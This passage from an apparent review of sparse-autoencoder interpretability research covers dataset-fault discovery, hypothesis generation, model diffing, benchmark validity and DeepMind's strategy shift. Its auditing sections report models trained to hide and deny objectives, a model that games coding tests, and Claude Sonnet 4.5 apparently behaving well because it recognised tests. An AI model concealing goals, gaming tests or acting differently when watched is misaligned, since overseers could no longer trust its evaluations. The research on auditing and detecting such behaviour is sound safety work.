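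Peng and colleagues attribute the negative results to two causes: autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations incompletely, and language models are trained to follow prompts. But an autoencoder's dictionary supplies a list of other concepts to consider, which a probe or a prompt for one concept doesn't.

Errors also matter less in discovery. A latent for surprise that fires on only half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still suggest surprise as a hypothesis. The researcher can then have a person or a language model label every headline for surprise and test the hypothesis on those labels, without using the latent again.

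This check catches false suggestions, but it cannot reveal concepts that were never suggested. If no latent represents a concept, or if its latent fires too inconsistently to stand out, the researcher has no suggestion to check. The absorption and low sensitivity described earlier make such omissions likely, and readers of a report on what an autoencoder found cannot tell how much it missed.

The argument also came after the results it explains, and the same five people wrote the hypothesis-generation paper that is one of its two main examples. They don't claim that autoencoders are useless for known concepts, and acknowledge that some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. The division explains why a bad probing score need not discourage someone who wants to explore. Exploration still needs a baseline, because people can also explore by reading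 examples, inspecting an ordinary probe or asking a language model to point out patterns.

### Faults in datasets

The simplest reported use is finding flaws in a labelled dataset. When Smith and colleagues prepared their harmful-request experiment, they looked for the latents that best separated harmful prompts from HarmBench from harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The team then saw that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while Alpaca included questions. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by labelling every prompt without a question as harmful.

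The latent pointed the team to the fault, which they confirmed by reading the prompts. They doubted that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone, without inspecting the data by hand, but they did not run a competing search to test this. They also note that the method does not need an autoencoder for the model under study, because the fault is in the text. Someone could run the data through Gemma 2 and its public autoencoders before using it to train a probe on a larger model.

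One of the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues used, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent, from a sparse autoencoder with about a million, seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences where it fired but the label was "grammatical" also looked ungrammatical to the team. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. The dataset's creators had found 13% disagreement when they checked the labels with native speakers. The models may share some mistakes, so 25% may overestimate the error rate.

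An ordinary logistic regression probe also flagged mislabelled sentences. Measured against the majority verdict on all the sentences, the latent, the probe and the original labels were about equally accurate, so the latent was no better at judging grammar overall. On the sentences that the dataset had apparently mislabelled, however, the latent was the most accurate, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression. This fits the team's expectation that wrong labels would mislead a latent less than a full probe. The latent's mistakes differed from the dataset's, which is useful for finding bad labels.

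In another dataset, which mixed human writing with text from ChatGPT, a latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team also found this flaw in the dataset without an autoencoder. They ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the probe responded most strongly to punctuation.

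*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* still calls interpretability work of this kind the best current case for autoencoders, partly because public descriptions of the latents make the search easier. It also predicts that the plain probe will miss some faults. A probe has one direction, and its strongest examples show whatever contributes most to that direction. If a dataset has three misleading patterns, a list of latents can show all three separately, while the probe's examples may show only the largest. This advantage is plausible, but the two datasets described do not demonstrate it, because the probe found the fault in both.

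### Hypotheses about labelled text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, made discovery into a procedure that others could test. The input is a set of texts, each with an outcome, such as headlines with their click rates. The method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. Convert each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers with a commercial embedding model, and train a small TopK autoencoder on the vectors.
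2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that leaves only a chosen number of them, such as 20.
3. Have GPT-4o describe what the texts that strongly activate each chosen latent have in common. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

The second step selects latents, but the researcher wants to know about the descriptions. Movva and colleagues therefore proved a limit on how much predictive power can be lost between the two. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then:

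```
S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall)
    / (the lower of: share of texts without the described property,
                     share of texts on which the latent is silent)
```

Precision and recall here measure how well the description matches the latent. Suppose a latent fires on 10% of headlines. Those headlines beat their rivals 65% of the time and other headlines 45% of the time, so the latent's S is 0.20. If the description also fits 10% of headlines, with precision and recall of 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the description's S must be at least 0.09. If precision and recall are 0.8, δ is 0.22 and the formula guarantees nothing. The description may still predict clicks, because the formula gives the worst case.

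*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* compares the method with three others. BERTopic groups texts into topics by their embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses.

In the first test, the team marked Wikipedia articles or congressional bills as positive if they belonged to any of five common categories (15 in one version), such as episodes of *The Simpsons*, and each method had to work out the categories from the positive and negative texts. In the second, each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of three real datasets: headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and congressional speeches with the speaker's party. For each hypothesis, a language model labelled texts kept back from training,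 and the team counted how many hypotheses still predicted the outcome after controlling for the other 19.

| Method | Match with planted categories (F1, average of three tests) | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Time and cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.57 | 45 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.51 | 23 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.21 | 24 | 905 minutes, $69.92 |
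| HypoGeniC | 0.17 | 20 | 575 minutes, $11.02 |

On the five-category Wikipedia test, HypotheSAEs recovered two categories exactly and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed New York state roads when the category was roads in the northeastern United States. It fell behind a rival on two measures, as BERTopic's descriptions of the bills were closer in wording to the planted ones and HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted star ratings slightly better.

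The two methods that rely most on language models were trained on at most 20,000 examples because more would have cost too much, while the autoencoder was trained on 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. Being able to use more data is a real advantage of cheap methods, but part of HypotheSAEs' lead on those datasets may come from it. On the headlines, every method had the full training set, and HypotheSAEs still produced 15 significant hypotheses, while the other three produced one, three and five.

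A hypothesis can be statistically significant without being a discovery. Movva and colleagues criticise HypoGeniC for hypotheses about restaurant reviews that restate the rating, such as disappointment with the experience. But their own significant hypotheses include that speeches criticising Republican leaders tend to come from Democrats and that enthusiastic exclamation marks go with high ratings. As a stronger check, they tested whether their hypotheses added to earlier researchers' findings. An older study of the same speeches had listed 300 phrases that predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from the autoencoder raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after accounting for the phrases. On the headlines, all 15 hypotheses added information to five from an earlier study that had used a language model and human checks.

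Searching a large dictionary also makes coincidences likely. With 1,000 latents and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 would appear to predict an outcome unrelated to any of them. Movva and colleagues guard against this by testing on texts kept out of training and using a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20 hypotheses. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) goes further and proposes generating very many hypotheses and checking them with formal tests designed for such large numbers.

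This is the best-controlled positive result for discovery, because it has planted answers, real data and comparisons with named alternative methods. But the autoencoders were tiny compared with those in Gemma Scope, and they were trained on text embeddings instead of a language model's activations on each token. The score measured how usefully the latents described texts, regardless of whether they matched anything a language model computes with.

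### Comparing what models write

A second group, Nick and Lily, ran text through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and treated each of about 65,000 latents in the model's autoencoder as a tag on the text (*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*). Smith and Nanda, who had worked on DeepMind's negative probing study, supervised the project. The text can come from any source, because Llama only processes it and does not have to generate it.

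To find out how models differ, researchers collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts from Grok 4, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine other models, and looked for latents that fired much more often on one model's answers than on the others'. A language model turned the largest differences into hypotheses, and a language-model judge checked how often each property occurred. Grok 4's answers, for example, more often pointed out ambiguities in a question and offered several readings. The hypotheses about the three named models held up. On average, the properties occurred 26 to 47 percentage points more often in the named model's answers than in those of the nearest other model.

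The baseline had a language model compare the answers pair by pair and summarise what it saw. Its hypotheses described smaller differences on average, and it processed 25.3 million tokens against 3.5 million for the autoencoder method. The averages leave out hypotheses that failed the check, so they give little information about how many false leads each method produced. The title of a 2026 paper by Kempf and others, including Nanda, *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*, suggests that the autoencoder method's advantage may depend on how well researchers build the baseline.

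Nick and Lily also planted patterns in a collection of 10,000 texts, such as Croatian writing full of emojis and baseball rules explained in slang, and looked for pairs of latents that fired together unusually often. Pairs related to the planted patterns appeared even when the planted texts were a small fraction of the collection. A language model that read the whole collection did not reliably find the patterns. But the people who examined the list of pairs knew what they had planted. Someone who didn't would have had to pick out the relevant pairs from a list that also contained badly described latents and pairs triggered by a single word.

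The descriptions were also a problem when the team had a model rewrite answers in an "organized" tone. One of the three latents that changed most was described as being about the Qt software framework and technical terms beginning with Q. In a separate test, the team tried to group tweets by sentiment and emotion using only the latents for those subjects, but the groups did not match the human labels. Groups made with ordinary embeddings did not match them either. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the project's later paper, presents low cost and flexibility as the main advantages over tools that rely solely on language models.

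### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Safety researchers have a more demanding use in mind, which is to find tendencies that a model conceals. In 2025, Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to deny it, then gave it to four teams who did not know the objective. Three teams found it. This shows that an audit can work, but the number of successful teams does not show how much sparse autoencoders contributed compared with the teams' other tools, skills and access. The same people cannot repeat the search without the autoencoder to measure its contribution, because they now know the answer.

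In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts each audit afresh. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

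The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had one extra tool in 12 of them. In each investigation, it wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The investigation succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The team ran each set-up 16 times on each model.

The autoencoder tool ran 50 general questions through the model. A language model discarded the tokens whose latents had no common theme, and the tool listed the 50 most active latents at each remaining token. Overall, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with chat alone, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that the autoencoder tool gave little benefit on any type of model. None of the best tools used the model's internals. In one, a second language model wrote many varied openings of raw text for the model to continue, and the agent read the continuations. The agent succeeded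 in 58.0% of investigations with that tool.

The autoencoder helped most on one model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, after seeing latents for AI governance and for criticism of governments and asking the model about AI policy. But three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. The case is weak evidence of how the autoencoder would perform on an unfamiliar model, because the team chose it as an illustration and the behaviour was one of six they had used while developing the tools.

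Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The latents included a relevant clue, one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed up the clue, so the failure may be partly due to the agent.

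The design may also have limited the autoencoder in two ways. Goodfire trained it on the original Llama model, so it could not have learned latents for anything that later training introduced. And the 50 general questions might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in certain situations. None of the tools that read or altered a model's internal state helped with the one that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. On the other hand, the models' narrow, deliberate training should have favoured such tools, because it can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. The results are evidence against using this autoencoder in this way to help an automated auditor. They do not show what a skilled person could do with an autoencoder trained on the model under investigation.

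### What a fair discovery test needs

The strength of this evidence is that the tasks are realistic. People do have to deal with mislabelled datasets and unnoticed biases in models' answers, and the faults that Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues found were real. The weakness is selection. A search that turns up a question-mark latent is interesting to report, while searches that find nothing useful usually go unreported. *AuditBench* is valuable partly because it counts the failures.

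In a fair test, the organisers would plant the facts to be found, so that they could count what each method misses as well as what it finds. The investigators should not know the facts in advance. This includes whoever reads the list of latents, who did know the pattern in the planted-pattern test. All investigators should have the same amount of time, since the practical claim for autoencoders is that they make searching quicker. *Takeaways* suggests that autoencoders might outperform other methods on a benchmark with many interpretability tasks and a short deadline.

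Sparse autoencoders should be compared with an ordinary probe and its strongest examples, a language model that reads the data, and plain conversation with the model under study. These other tools need comparable preparation. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered their autoencoder output several times before the agent could use it, and their text-completion tool was no better than chat until they added a second model to write the prompts. Another control would be a dictionary with random directions, presented in the same way and with descriptions written by the same procedure. If investigators did as well with that, the real latents would be helping only by prompting them to think of more possibilities.

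Scoring should also penalise false alarms. *AuditBench* gives an agent ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones, so the agent can succeed without knowing which guess is right. Someone auditing a real model would have to investigate all ten.

The same requirements apply when a developer cites a latent in a safety assessment. If a latent labelled "deception" fires during a test, readers need to know how many latents the staff searched, whether they picked this one before or after seeing the model's behaviour, and whether changing its activation changed that behaviour. They also need to know whether someone reading the transcripts without seeing the latents would have raised the same concern.

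## Who changed the standards, and whether the old ones misled

Between 2022 and 2026, researchers moved from asking whether a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well to asking whether to use it instead of a simpler tool. Author lists, acknowledgements and strategy posts show that many of those who pushed for this change had built the autoencoders themselves. These documents also help settle whether the early measures led researchers to work on the wrong things.

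### When each standard appeared

The table dates each standard by its first appearance in work on autoencoders, or in the earlier research that autoencoder builders borrowed from.

| Date | Who | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Toy networks whose features researchers know in advance |
| May 2023 | Bills and colleagues, OpenAI | A language model describes a unit and predicts where it fires |
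| May 2023 | Gurnee and colleagues | k-sparse probes, at first on neurons |
| Autumn 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic | L0, reconstruction and automated scores for latents |
| April 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Frontier at equal training computation, with blinded human ratings |
| May 2024 | Makelov and colleagues | Comparison with a dictionary built from labels, and with random directions |
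| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues, OpenAI | One-latent probes on 61 tasks, and three other measures |
| August 2024 | Karvonen, Wright and colleagues | Recovery of chess and Othello positions |
| September 2024 | Chanin and colleagues | Feature absorption |
| October 2024 | Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning, compared with a fine-tuning method |
| December 2024 | Karvonen and colleagues | SAEBench, eight metrics in one suite |
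| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues, Stanford | Steering and detection compared with prompting, fine-tuning and simple vectors |
| By March 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues; Smith and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Detection compared with well-tuned linear probes |
| 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues | Comparison with autoencoders that keep some of their weights at random values |
| 2026 | Sheshadri and colleagues | Planted behaviours for an auditor to find, with and without an autoencoder |
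| May 2026 | Chanin | Tests of the metrics themselves |

Linear probes and prompts are older than sparse autoencoders for language models, but comparing autoencoders with them became a standard only in 2025. Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained autoencoders with fixed random directions in May 2024, before Korznikov and colleagues used similar frozen controls.

The older measures are still in use. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, name variance explained as one of the two common ways to evaluate an autoencoder. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) takes all its metrics from SAEBench, including L0, explained variance and sparse probing. But a loss on the frontier between sparsity and explained variance now counts less against a new method. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) argues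 for a new training method on the basis of five metrics, though it reports a small loss in explained variance at some sparsity levels. On a 2024 frontier plot, that method would have looked worse than what came before.

### Builders and critics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team designed Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, released Gemma Scope, published the negative results on harmful requests and then released a second suite. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes that suite. The table shows which team members are authors of each work and of SAEBench.

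| Date | Work | Nanda | Conmy | Rajamanoharan | Lieberum | Kramár | Smith | Shah | McDougall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gated design, Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| August 2024 | Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| March 2025 | Negative probing results, Smith and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
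| March 2025 | SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |

Seven of the Gated paper's eight authors also co-wrote the negative results a year later, and all six Gemma Scope 2 authors had co-written them too.

This overlap makes the negative results more credible in one respect, because these researchers knew how to train autoencoders and had reasons to hope they worked, so hostility or lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. But it also means that several papers that look like separate confirmations share authors, autoencoders and assumptions. Smith and colleagues cited three parallel projects with negative results, on probing, unlearning and steering. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on the probing study and Conmy on the unlearning study, so only the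 steering result, from Stanford, came from a group with no member of the DeepMind team.

SAEBench has similar links. Lau, Farrell and Conmy, who wrote the negative unlearning paper, helped turn their experiment into one of its metrics. Chanin, the lead author of the absorption paper, implemented the absorption metric with Demian Till, and in 2026 audited the suite he had helped write. He left absorption out of the audit because it diagnoses one fault and does not measure overall quality. Neuronpedia also describes him as an active developer of SAELens, a library for training autoencoders. Johnny Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, whom Google DeepMind (2024) thanked for helping with the first Gemma Scope, were joint first authors of SAEBench. Nanda supervised the benchmark with Samuel Marks of Anthropic and co-wrote the December 2024 post on the Matryoshka design, which scored best on most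 of the benchmark's metrics.

None of this shows that anyone biased a result, but it does give the outside groups' findings extra weight. The Stanford team behind AxBench had its own stake because it was promoting a rival method, ReFT-r1. However, it reported that prompting beat that method too.

### The MATS programme and its grants

Karvonen and colleagues developed SAEBench within the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, funded the project, and the cloud-computing company Lambda granted Karvonen computing time. Four of the 15 authors, including the two project leads, listed themselves as independent researchers.

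MATS thus gave people without a job at a large AI company the supervision and money to test what those companies had released. The benchmark paper credits the programme with making such a varied collaboration possible. According to its statement of contributions, Karvonen, Rager, Nanda and Marks chose the evaluations, so the mentors helped decide what the benchmark would reward. Chanin lists MATS as one of his affiliations on the 2026 audit, so the programme also had a part in criticising the benchmark.

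### DeepMind's statement of March 2025

Smith and colleagues published their conclusions about strategy with their probing results. Much of the field, including their own team, had worked extensively on autoencoders without a list of true features to check them against. The team thought that current autoencoders were far from finding a model's true concepts, and was unsure whether such concepts exist. But an imperfect tool could still be useful if it showed, for example, whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

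The team reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with work that ambitious, they should already make something new possible. So it looked for a downstream task, meaning one that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability, and compared autoencoders with well-built baselines on it. Even coming close to the baselines by a clearly different route would have counted in an autoencoder's favour.

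One can dispute the step from future usefulness to present usefulness, because a method for exploring models might be worth improving before it beats other methods on a fixed task. Detecting harmful requests also involves a concept named in advance, and Peng and colleagues later argued that autoencoders have least to offer on such tasks. The team recognised part of this problem, writing that a single failure may only mean that the task suited autoencoders badly, and that a single success may not carry over to cases that were not hand-picked.

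For that reason, Smith and colleagues did not treat their own result as decisive. They called it disheartening but not enough by itself to change direction, and cited the parallel negative results as the rest of their reason for doing so. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find compelling cases where they beat baselines. The few clear wins, such as blocking regular expressions, came from narrow or contrived settings.

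The team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority for the time being and to work on other problems, such as comparing models with one another, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to have some good uses, especially in tracking down the causes of puzzling behaviour, and said they would keep them among their tools. They did not think everyone should stop working on autoencoders. They also thought it very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, so they avoided predicting what future autoencoders would be unable to do.

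They advised people who continued working on sparse autoencoders to spend much less effort on small, successive gains on the reconstruction–sparsity frontier. They recommended starting from a known fault, working out why it happens, changing the design and checking that the fault has shrunk. Their example was Matryoshka autoencoders, which nearly removed absorption on one test. They also suggested looking for ways to train autoencoders of acceptable quality with much less compute, since a tool need not be as accurate as possible if nobody expects it to find the true concepts.

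### The team's later posts

Nanda's public position hardened over the rest of 2025. In September, Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda's most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". Around 1 December, the Google DeepMind team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda also presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now wanted each project to start from a real safety goal and measure progress on an objective task that stands in for that goal, which the post calls a "proxy task". This is close to what the March statement called a downstream task.

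Autoencoders are the post's main cautionary example. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress on the frontier, and that it would have learned much faster from tasks. It had taken up autoencoders as a possible way to get an interpretable version of any activation, but six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it felt that it had learned little about whether they could provide one. New designs had lowered the error, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what an autoencoder with a given error could do.

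The post also describes a case from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it. The DeepMind team said that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier. This is a single second-hand case, but it concerned a real problem in a model that Anthropic was preparing to release.

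Later the same month, the team at Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the largest set of autoencoders yet. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The release came nine months after the March statement, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues attributed the release to a surge of work in which researchers used autoencoders to study how models carry out complex behaviour. The team could meet that demand while still doing less research on improving the tools.

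The new release also reflects the changed standard. The team trained its autoencoders with the Matryoshka technique, which scores worse on the frontier but, according to the team, helps them detect more useful concepts and corrects some flaws of the first Gemma Scope.

### Anthropic, OpenAI, EleutherAI and others

Criticism of autoencoders also came from outside DeepMind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) had authors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode Research and several universities. Smith and colleagues referred readers to it for a longer list of faults. One of its Anthropic authors, Jeff Wu, had worked on OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder paper.

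Anthropic's researchers have kept latents as one tool among several. According to the *Pragmatic Vision* post, Lindsey's team starts from an interesting question or behaviour and investigates it using latents, probes, steering and anything else that helps. The team finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially useful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Lindsey supplied this contrast and commented on a draft, so the account is probably fair. The two groups agree that a finding needs an outside test but differ on how early the test should guide the work.

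EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built on OpenAI's automated scoring. Its researchers' views have to be inferred mainly from their papers. Paulo and Belrose criticised the standard scores and proposed better ones, which suggests they want to improve how autoencoders are measured rather than abandon autoencoders. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, has also kept adding new designs to its library, and now offers ways to train small autoencoders on synthetic data.

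The pragmatic turn met resistance. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared in reply within a week. One commenter on DeepMind's post doubted that anyone can tell in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and thought that asking for this steers people away from important science. Another, a longtime critic of the field, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. The DeepMind team agreed that curiosity-driven research may produce the biggest insights and that some researchers should pursue it, but argued that too many do, because they enjoy it.

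### Did the frontier mislead researchers?

A metric misled people only if it rose, what it was meant to measure did not rise with it, and people used it to make decisions.

Nobody disputes the rise. Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders each improved on the ReLU design during 2024.

Whether the target failed to improve depends on how it is defined. Detection of named concepts barely improved, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant trend across eight designs. Separation of concepts did improve. In SAEBench, every newer design beat ReLU on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Chanin's audit later found SCR and TPP unreliable, so the evidence of improvement now comes mostly from absorption and RAVEL. The DeepMind team also noted that larger autoencoders capture new concepts that smaller ones had left in their error, so lower error sometimes indicates a real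 improvement. But the largest gain on absorption came from the Matryoshka design, which was worse than its rivals on the frontier.

There is strong evidence that researchers acted on the frontier in one kind of decision, judging new designs. The Gated paper's abstract leads with a Pareto improvement, while the human ratings, which found the latents comparably interpretable, come last in its list of contributions. Before the paper appeared, a progress update from Google DeepMind described the design as "a moderate Pareto-improvement". Karvonen and colleagues wrote that this tradeoff was typically the primary metric for new designs and that interpretability results were often secondary or inconclusive. The people who built several of those designs have said that the measure slowed them down. Their admission carries weight because it counts against their own work, but the post containing it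 argues for a new approach, and nobody can observe what they would have learned otherwise.

The evidence that the frontier increased the total effort spent on autoencoders is much weaker. The same progress update, from spring 2024, already listed scaling up autoencoders and studying their basic science as the team's two main goals. The team said it hoped to get an interpretable version of any activation, and that hope came from the readable latents of 2023, not from a frontier plot. The March 2025 statement ties the field's investment to the same hope. Its remark about over-investment is openly speculative and gives no figures for money or staff and no comparison with other kinds of research. The frontier plausibly determined what people did once they were working on autoencoders, but it probably wasn't why they started.

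The 2024 papers gave readers fair notice of their limits, so the researchers did not misinform them. The Gated team wrote that its two metrics "do not paint the full picture of SAE quality", and ran its human study for that reason. OpenAI's team warned that the frontier was not the goal. But the warnings did not change the work, since Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and others followed the Gated design with JumpReLU, which they also presented mainly through its frontier.

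A stronger defence is that nothing better was available, which is partly true. The spring 2024 update describes attempts to find a setting with known answers. The team tried Tracr, which compiles written programs into transformers, so researchers know what the network computes. They concluded that compressing such a network to produce superposition may be very difficult without changing the program it runs. They also tried the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but found them too simple to stand in for a language model. Automated interpretability scores added some information, but the team suspected they were systematically biased.

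Researchers could, however, have compared autoencoders with a simple baseline before 2025. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues published their work on sparse probing in May 2023, and OpenAI ran its 61 probe tasks in June 2024. DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests needed only about 9,000 prompts and a linear probe, both of which were possible before 2025. An earlier test would have used smaller and less mature autoencoders, and a failure might have persuaded nobody. That became a weaker reason not to run the test after August 2024, when Gemma Scope supplied autoencoders for a capable chat model. The charge that the old standards misled researchers is therefore strongest for the second half of 2024, and as a criticism of which improvements they chose to pursue.

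### Can the newer standards mislead too?

Designers of psychological and educational tests use the term construct validity for whether a score measures the quality, or construct, it is said to measure, such as mathematical ability. The score is only evidence of that quality, and a test can give the same result every time while measuring something else. Chanin makes this point about autoencoders, arguing that any deterministic function of the latents, however arbitrary, would pass a repeatability check.

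Explained variance shows how this happens. In some language models, a few extreme values called massive activations put up to 99.9% of the variation in the activations along a single direction. Suppose an autoencoder copies that direction perfectly and misses a third of everything else:

```
explained variance = 1 − (share outside the main direction × part of it missed)
                   = 1 − (0.001 × 0.33)
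                   ≈ 99.97%
```

Delisle and Tan report a similar dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. The 99.96% score is calculated correctly, but it almost entirely reflects one direction, and readers will take it to describe the whole activation. Removing that direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction gave better autoencoders, with up to 33.9% less error on the remaining content.

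The benchmarks have the same problem in other forms. Chanin tested SCR and TPP on the planted features of *SynthSAEBench*. When the test removed many latents, SCR tended to be lower for dictionaries that matched the planted features better. On real activations, both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 latents, as if training made autoencoders worse. Karvonen and colleagues had found that both scores rose on average, so the result depends on settings that a user might think unimportant.

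Noise is a further difficulty. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one unchanged Gemma Scope autoencoder and calculated how far two single runs must differ before the difference means anything:

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| SAEBench's original probing test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
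| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP at that setting, a rival would have to score almost twice as high for one run of each to be enough to distinguish them. Chanin then trained four versions of the Matryoshka design, three times each with different random starting points. Only seven of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

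The oldest measures are thus still the most sensitive, although they are further from what people want to know. This helps explain why the frontier attracted so much effort. A team that makes small changes to a design can see their effect on reconstruction error within a day, while a benchmark closer to the goal may show only noise. The audit suggests using more data. The most dependable test was the version of sparse probing from Kantamneni and colleagues, which uses 113 datasets instead of five.

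Adding datasets does not settle which tasks belong in the test, and most comparisons with baselines still concern concepts named in advance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum critique of DeepMind's approach, objects that interpretability methods have extra overhead and must compete with methods that do not. On this view, the methods that survive are those that perform well enough on the tasks, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team had already argued that a task can test understanding, as when auditors look for a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. But the team also admitted that the best-known example has a weakness, because the auditors' dataset included some plainly suspicious training documents and some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them.

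The outcome can also depend on details of a task that have little to do with interpretability. The DeepMind team mentions one study in which autoencoders seemed to detect personal information better than other methods, but adds that they did worse than those methods when the test used only English text.

Its post also warns against optimising too hard for any proxy measure. A lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly states that it should lie would score perfectly on a benchmark of such statements but miss a model that lies more carefully. Autoencoder design now faces a milder version of this risk. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* chose its default masking rate because it gave the best results across its metrics, then reported gains on those same metrics. Some of the gain may come from tuning to the tests, as some of the gains on the frontier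 did in 2024.
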